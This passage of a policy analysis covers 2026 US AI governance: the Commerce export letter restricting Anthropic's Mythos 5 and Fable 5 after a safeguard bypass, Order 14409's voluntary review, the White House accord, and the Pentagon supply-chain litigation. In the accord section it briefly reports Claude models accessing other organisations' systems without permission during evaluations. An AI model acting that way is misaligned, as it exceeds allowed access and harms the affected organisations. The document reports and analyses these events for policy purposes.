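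On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic could now give access to Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which made sense because the government could vet its users.

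Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

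The agreement to cooperate on future models went well beyond the flaw that Amazon had found. The department had sent a letter about two products and written no rule, but it gained influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The legal authorities in the letter

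According to Just Security, this is-informed letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered foreign nationals everywhere. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited.

One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence. Exporters need a licence if they know an item is for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation applies to items that aren't on the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The department could therefore use the regulation without first adding the models to the list.

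Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He gave no supporting facts and did not say which intelligence uses he had in mind.

The regulation names a few countries, but Lutnick's order also barred Canadians. The government's best answer is probably that users can hide who they are. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through Canada, so a ban limited to China would stop only honest users. But the officer could just as easily go through an American, whom the order didn't cover. The same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any powerful online service.

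Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. According to the text on GovInfo, it lets the department impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is exactly what the Anthropic letter did. However, the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a slower process, which must "include a notice and comment period".

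On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluations behind it. Kessler said in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

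His answer is more convincing for the military-intelligence regulation than for § 4817. ECRA exempts the department from the comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress wrote this comment period into ECRA itself. § 4817 gave the letter little support unless the department had already identified frontier models as an emerging technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

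### Whether using a model counts as an export

Even if those provisions covered the two models, the department could require a licence only for an export. Lutnick's letter applied to sending the models abroad and to releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States, which would be a deemed export.

A person who uses Fable 5 receives answers to prompts, but not the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access isn't a release either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. When Anthropic employees work directly with the weights, however, that access probably is a release.

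The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from Claude this way.

The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translation called object code, which people generally can't. Engineers can work back from object code to source code, though with difficulty and inefficiently. The deemed-export rule covers source code but still expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's reply one.

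The analogy arguably understates Anthropic's case, because someone with object code has the whole working program, while a Fable 5 user has only some answers. But the exclusion belongs to the deemed-export rule, so it helps foreign nationals in the United States more than those abroad. For users abroad, the government's main obstacle was the bureau's own 2009 advice that providing computing power remotely is not an export.

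An exception for software that a company has already distributed widely also creates a difficulty for the government. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already released the model to a vast number of people and might qualify for the exception. Otherwise, an ordinary user's conversation with the model wasn't a release.

Rozenshtein raises the theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology. This theory avoids the dispute about release because the user plainly receives the answer. It relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items.

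But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any type of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. Until a model writes an answer, there is also at most a possibility that a user will get it. To justify a complete ban under this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. That was the fact in dispute, and the government never published its evidence.

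Other legal routes also had problems. The bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled some model weights. A control on weights also would not have covered ordinary users. Sanctions under IEEPA can apply to services more easily, and the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA exempts informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

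The order was therefore on its firmest ground for employees who handled the weights, who were a tiny fraction of the people it affected.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did on June 23, in *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*. The California company uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

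Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable 5 counted as informational material. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement.

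The case would have been hard to win even with good arguments about the word "release", because ECRA rules out the usual challenge to an agency's reasoning. Legion had to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

Lutnick lifted the last controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public report of a ruling or a dismissal. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, but they sometimes make an exception if a dispute is too brief to litigate and the same party is likely to face it again. Lutnick's warning that he might reimpose the controls would help Legion argue for that exception. The legality of using an is-informed letter against a model remains untested.

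### Why the department could act so quickly

The letter arrived about a day after Jassy's warning because Lutnick needed no standard, no hearing and no published reasons.

No regulation defines how badly a model's safeguards must fail before the department can restrict it. An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level of ability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This is a loose standard based on a model's overall ability, but the order followed a particular bypass whose effects Anthropic could reproduce with much weaker models. Anthropic objected that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

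Amodei could argue with officials by phone, but Anthropic had no right to see the evidence or put its case to anyone independent. The company said it received only verbal evidence of the flaw. Even a short hearing could have revealed that Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, and that the order would lock out foreign researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. The department took 14 days to let Anthropic's foreign staff back in. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

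The department did not publish the letter, so the public learned its contents from journalists. Secrecy is bad for democracy, and here it also left other developers unable to tell what they needed to fix. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Officials depend on companies for much of what they know about new models, so less openness could make them slower to spot the next danger.

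### The case for acting without a hearing

Supporters of the order can answer that a real danger would have called for an order like this one. If the bypass had given a foreign intelligence service full use of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, the service could have broken into many systems during a week of hearings. Publishing the reasons would have alerted other attackers that a bypass existed, and a standard written months earlier might not have covered it. Officials couldn't be certain that Friday how bad the flaw was, and losing a model for a few weeks does far less harm than a major attack. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

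This is a strong defence of the shutdown on Friday, June 12, but a much weaker defence of the two and a half weeks that followed. The department could have shown Anthropic its evidence over the weekend and let an independent official review the order within days, without delaying the shutdown.

The order was also a poor match for the danger. Lutnick restricted foreigners' access, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have complied with the order and kept Fable 5 running for all American users without fixing the flaw. The order worked as an emergency shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't make those checks.

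No one knew on June 12 that the order would be brief, either. The earlier calculation, which used invented figures, found an order worth issuing even if the chance of real danger was only about 3%, provided the government could correct it in 18 days. But Lutnick set no end date and no criteria for lifting the order, and no court or independent official had to review it. The order ended after 18 days because Anthropic and the department reached a deal.

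## Voluntary frameworks and the pressure behind them

No statute required Anthropic to promise to cooperate with the government on future models, but the promise helped get Fable 5 back on the market. In much of US AI policy in 2026, companies similarly agree to things that nobody has clear legal power to order, while dealing with officials who can hurt them by other means.

A voluntary framework is a set of terms that a government proposes and a company can decline without breaking the law. This legal definition leaves open whether the company had a real choice.

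### When agreement counts as voluntary

To judge whether a company agreed voluntarily, it is more useful to ask what happens if it refuses than whether the government has leverage over it. Governments always have some leverage, because they buy software, grant licences and pass laws, so a test based on leverage would make every agreement involuntary. If a company that refuses only misses a benefit, such as early advice from government testers, it has a free choice. If officials threaten to leave it worse off than if they had never asked, they are applying pressure, and it then matters whether they have the right to carry out the threat.

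The Pentagon is free to stop buying a model because it dislikes the developer's terms, but not to punish the developer for criticising the government. A company that signs a voluntary framework because it fears a stricter statute is also under pressure, but Congress is entitled to pass that statute.

Companies also have reason to worry that voluntary commitments will become mandatory. Fifteen AI companies made safety commitments to Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), Order 14110 built on those commitments, and that order included the compulsory reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

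### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is mainly about hacking. Section 3, the part that concerns AI developers, sets up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and helps defend military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
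2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly so that critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks can fix its weaknesses first.

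The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long early access can last. The government and a developer could therefore agree to keep a model restricted to a few partners indefinitely. The order also gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming.

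Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause applies only to section 3. According to the White House text, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department did not contradict the order when it restricted the two Anthropic models ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that shares a model and thinks officials chose its partners unfairly can't sue under it.

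### Why the order is voluntary

The order goes back to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and others in the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

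A licensing order would also have been weak in court. Trump cited no statute for Order 14409, and Just Security argues that judges would have immediately blocked a permit system without even an arguable statutory basis. A voluntary framework avoided that problem. It also fit existing practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. CSIS therefore sees the order largely as an extension of those arrangements to more agencies.

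Even a voluntary order nearly failed. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on May 21, but the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead.

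The draft already disclaimed any licensing power. The main change cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won little, since Trump signed "practically the same document" twelve days later.

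The shorter window reduces the number of models under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, a 90-day window would have kept about six under review at any one time, and a 30-day window about two. The 30-day window is easier to staff, but it gives testers a third as much time with each model.

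The episode also shows that the administration faced pressure both for and against stricter oversight. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe voluntary review as the upper limit of the administration's AI policy, because people speaking for the industry could stall even an order that companies were free to ignore. Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's own former strategist, Steve Bannon, and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory.

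### The accord of September 29

Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, did not sign.

The accord's one page of terms covers internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. According to Mascellino, the controls should monitor a model's alignment as well as its cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep it from hacking other systems. The board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

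The clause on hacking responds to reported incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

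No regulator enforces the accord. It relies on a company's own staff, its directors and an auditor that the company presumably hires. A company that falsely claims in public to follow the accord might face lawsuits from customers or investors it misled, but the suits would be over the false claim, not the broken promise to the White House. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu, and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

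The most likely sanction for breaking the accord is informal. A president who considers the accord "morally binding" also controls federal contracts and the department that issues export letters. Those powers could make companies take the accord seriously, but a president could just as easily use them against a company that had kept every promise.

Trump signed an order on terminology the same day, unrelated to these controls. It covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that US law gives to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which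 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest evidence of what can happen to a company that refuses. The facts are mostly undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It had no technical way to enforce either against the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

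On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with his department, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act against it.

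Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

This negotiation was not meaningfully voluntary. Hegseth could have ended it by buying from another company, which was his right. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument to the judges and added that the government typically reserves the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries.

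The Pentagon's best answer is that a military can't depend on a supplier that claims a say in how it fights, and must also keep that supplier's product out of its contractors' systems. That would justify removing Claude from military systems, but not barring contractors from using it for unrelated civilian work.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law. The Washington case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). That provision comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

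On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the fair procedure the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. It also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under § 3252.

The evidence on motive was strong. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, then backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they couldn't trust a company that had been "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet immediately after the ban, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic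 and telling the company "we are very close here".

On September 25, however, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the second designation. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its information systems as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

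The two rulings can both be in force because they concern different measures. The California court considered a ban that reached contractors' unrelated business, while the D.C. Circuit considered the narrower decision to keep Claude out of the department's own systems, including those that contractors handle. The courts disagree, however, about how good the government's evidence was.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The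 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The appeals ruling matters beyond Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A contractor that refuses a government request may now face consequences beyond a lost sale.

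The role of this fear in the later agreements is harder to judge. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, but its leaders had long argued for outside checks on AI, so it had other reasons to sign. Google and OpenAI also signed, though neither had received such a designation. OpenAI even told Politico it would push for mandatory evaluations.

### Fast cooperation or bargaining among insiders

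Defenders of voluntary frameworks start from the government's limited knowledge of frontier AI. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) that only the companies that build frontier models can see what the models can do, unless officials get early access. Companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator that is looking for violations. Cooperation can also start quickly because it doesn't require a new law or rule, as the Commerce Department's testing agreements show.

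Such frameworks are also easy to update. The NSA can revise a classified test whenever models improve. Because the test measures what a model can do, it avoids the weakness of Biden's reporting threshold, which counted computing operations. But Nguyen warns that a model may look harmless on its own and still be a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software, and that evaluators will have to keep up with changes that take months rather than years.

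The simplest objection is that a dangerous developer can choose not to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models become a target for attackers. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, expects the leading American companies to take part, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", but notes that researchers have already reproduced some of Mythos's methods with models that anyone can download.

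Just Security objects more broadly that the order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. The largest developers can therefore help write the rules about who gets the best models first, and gain the standing of government partners while smaller competitors are left out. The law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worries more about how the government could use its power. He told O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, that officials could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

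Events in August supported the worry about insiders. At a meeting on August 4, the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. It did not publish the framework, which made smaller AI developers unhappy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what the agency looks for. But that doesn't justify hiding how the government chooses trusted partners, how long their head start lasts, or how a company can contest a decision. Officials could publish those rules and take comments without delaying any tests.

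Frazier and Rozenshtein offer the best defence of a written framework, even a flawed one. Without it, officials would still seek access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. They think stable rules will have to come from Congress, at least under an administration that one phone call can persuade to change course. A statute could also specify what officials may do to a company that refuses. Until then, the framework may be optional for a company on good terms with the White House but much harder to refuse for one already blacklisted.

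## From signature to obligation: how fast executive orders are

Order 14409 was nine weeks old when the White House showed AI companies its finished framework on August 4, 2026, and the order had given no company a new legal duty. Trump had deliberately made it voluntary. But even when a president wants to bind companies, the binding requirements can take effect long after the order is signed, or fail to take effect at all.

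Implementation lag is the time between the signing of an order and the first obligation that carries a penalty. An order that needs a new regulation passes through six stages:

1. **Drafting:** officials write the order and argue about it.
2. **Signature:** the president signs.
3. **Agency deadline:** an agency has to do what the president asked by a set date.
4. **Proposal:** the agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments.
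5. **Final rule:** the agency publishes the binding text.
6. **First enforceable duty:** a company has to do something or face a penalty, sometimes months after the rule takes effect.

The lag runs from the second stage to the sixth, so it excludes drafting, which also affects how quickly a government responds to a danger. In *By Executive Order* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige used archives to examine more than 500 orders from the 1930s onwards and more than 200 that officials negotiated but presidents never issued. Agencies had proposed most of them, and officials across the executive branch then bargained over the texts.

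Order 14409 was drafted quickly. White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans about a week before May 5, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump signed the order about five weeks after those briefings, despite cancelling the first signing.

### The timetable of the 2023 order

Biden signed Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from AI developers. On January 26, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The department had not issued a rule, despite Akin's title.

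The Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, according to the rule it proposed that September, which is available on GovInfo. The survey required reports from companies that the bureau had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the kind the order covered. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, gives the same account.

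The bureau could act on day 88 because it already had the legal authority and paperwork approval it needed. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a survey needs no new rule. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request for information unless the request carries a valid control number from the White House budget office. The bureau already had one for its surveys of American industry. It planned to use that number for the permanent rule, and presumably used it in January too.

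A survey is a weaker tool than a rule, though. Biden had asked for continuing reports, but this survey was a single request. It also reached only companies the bureau already knew about, so a developer it had overlooked had no duty to report. The proposed rule would have required every company that crossed the thresholds to report without being asked.

The permanent rule took much longer:

- **Day 315 (September 9, 2024):** the bureau released the proposal, as it announced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).
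- **Day 347 (October 11, 2024):** comments closed.
- **Day 448 (January 20, 2025):** Trump revoked the order, and the bureau had issued no final rule.

Most of the delay in this case was inside the government, although people most often blame public comment for delays in rulemaking. The bureau spent 227 days, roughly half of the order's life, getting from the survey to a proposal. The public then had only 30 days to comment, about 7% of the order's life. Another 101 days passed between the end of the comment period and the revocation.

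Even a final rule would not have produced information immediately. Companies would have sent short notices on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, including some on red-team results, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. If the rule had taken effect in December 2024, the first notices would have been due on day 443, five days before Trump took office, and most of the detailed answers would have been due after he took office.

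The missing rule probably made little difference to the government at first. The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which were set above all or virtually all models then in use. With so few companies, the bureau could have sent another survey every few months. But officials would have had to choose to send each survey, whereas a rule would have required reports until the bureau repealed it.

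### China's interim measures

China's main rule on generative AI went from draft to binding law in 126 days. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. It and six other government bodies published the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on July 13, and the measures took effect on August 15. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

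The American bureau had slightly longer, 133 days between its proposal and Trump's revocation, but did not finish. The two comment periods lasted 29 and 30 days.

Comments, or at least pressure from within the government and industry, seem to have changed the Chinese text. The draft would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulator also dropped a requirement that companies retrain a model within three months to keep it from repeating prohibited content. Even a quick process can therefore correct some mistakes.

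But part of China's speed comes from weaker checks. Chinese companies can't sue to overturn this kind of rule, whereas an American agency usually has to answer important objections well enough to survive a lawsuit. The Chinese regulator also faced no change of government halfway through. Counting from the published draft also makes China look faster, because it leaves out the time officials spent preparing the draft, which outsiders don't know. The count for Order 14110 starts at its signature, so it includes that preparation.

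### Whether agencies met the deadlines in Order 14409

In Order 14409, Trump set a deadline of July 2, 2026, for five tasks and August 1 for three others, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, responded fastest. It had until July 2 to issue binding directives to other agencies. On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order, it issued one telling agencies to fix the riskiest software flaws first (CISA, 2026). The agency's bulletin does not mention the order, but its acting director had announced the directive on June 4, two days after the signing, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). The directive updated two older ones, from 2019 and 2021, so CISA had probably begun the work before Trump signed the order.

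Agencies then got 180 days to meet the new patching deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov. That period ends on December 7, 2026, or day 188. The directive covers only part of what Trump asked CISA to do. He had also asked it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which a directive to federal agencies doesn't do.

The Treasury had until July 2 to form a clearinghouse through which the government and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. That was 42 days after the order and 12 days after the deadline, but the Treasury may have formed it earlier, since the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had "already begun"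 to take in and rank vulnerabilities. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) calls the launch the first operational step under that part of the order. Mayer Brown notes that it was still unclear which companies would take part, how officials would choose the software to test, and how long participants would keep a flaw secret.

The voluntary framework was due on August 1, and the evidence that it was finished on time is a White House official's statement. On August 3, the official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation without details. Trump's order classifies the tests for measuring models' hacking abilities, but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are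 going to broadcast them to everyone". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished as of October 13.

Leaked details raise doubts about how complete the framework was. People briefed on it said that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Developers need that definition to know whether their next model is covered. Officials can finish a document by its deadline while leaving its hardest question unresolved.

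It is hard to tell what happened to the other five tasks:

- **National security systems (July 2):** the committee that oversees the government's most sensitive computers had to "prioritize" their defence. Trump signed a memorandum in June that re-established the committee, according to White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), but a new mandate doesn't prove that the committee did the work.
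- **Military systems (July 2):** the Pentagon had the same vague instruction, and there is no public report of what it did.
- **Grants (July 2):** the White House budget office had to find out whether existing grant programmes could pay for AI tools that detect software flaws. There is no public report of its answer.
- **Classified tests (August 1):** the official who said the framework was complete did not mention the tests, and outsiders can't check.
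- **Cybersecurity hiring (August 1):** the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had to expand recruitment through Tech Force, a programme that hires technologists for two years. On July 30 it urged agencies to use Tech Force to fill AI and cybersecurity jobs, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). That may have been its response to the order.

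For one of the eight tasks, the agency visibly acted on time and completed at least part of the work. Another task appears to have been late, an official said a third was on time, and the other five cannot be judged from public evidence. Some of that secrecy is reasonable for military networks, but it is harder to defend for grants.

### The cases in days

The periods start at different points: signature for executive orders, the effective date for the AI Diffusion Rule, the release of the text for the chip rule, and publication of the draft for China's measures.

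| Measure | Day 0 | Steps on the way | First enforceable duty on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | None | Day 0 |
| Rule on chips for remote use | November 15, 2026 | None | Day 4 |
| Order 14110, one-time survey | October 30, 2023 | Survey issued on day 88 | Reply to the survey, after day 88 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | Non-enforcement announced on day 120 | Due on day 122, never enforced |
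| China's interim measures | April 11, 2023 | Comments closed on day 29, final text on day 93 | Day 126 |
| Order 14110, quarterly reports | October 30, 2023 | Proposal on day 315, revocation on day 448 | Never |
| 2021 order on cloud customers | January 19, 2021 | Proposal on day 1,105 | None by December 2026 |
| Order 14409, model review | June 2, 2026 | Framework reportedly complete by day 60 | None, because review is voluntary |

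The fast measures relied on powers that officials could use immediately, without first putting a rule out for public comment. Both American measures that needed an ordinary rule stalled. Signing is quick in every case, so its speed is little help in predicting when a company will have to act.

An 88-day lag is still short compared with the time Congress takes on AI bills. The argument that executive orders are fast therefore holds for a one-time demand for information, but the 2023 order does not support it for standing duties on AI developers.

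### Research on whether agencies carry out orders

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. In a 2015 article that takes its title from that remark, the political scientist Joshua Kennedy found that some agencies respond to executive orders more readily than others, partly because of features of the agencies.

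The best numbers on how agencies carry out AI orders come from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford. They broke two Trump orders from 2019 and 2020, and one statute from 2020, into 45 requirements. They searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one, and could verify fewer than 40%. They also checked up to 220 agencies for the public lists of AI uses that one order required. Nearly half had not published one, including some that clearly used machine learning.

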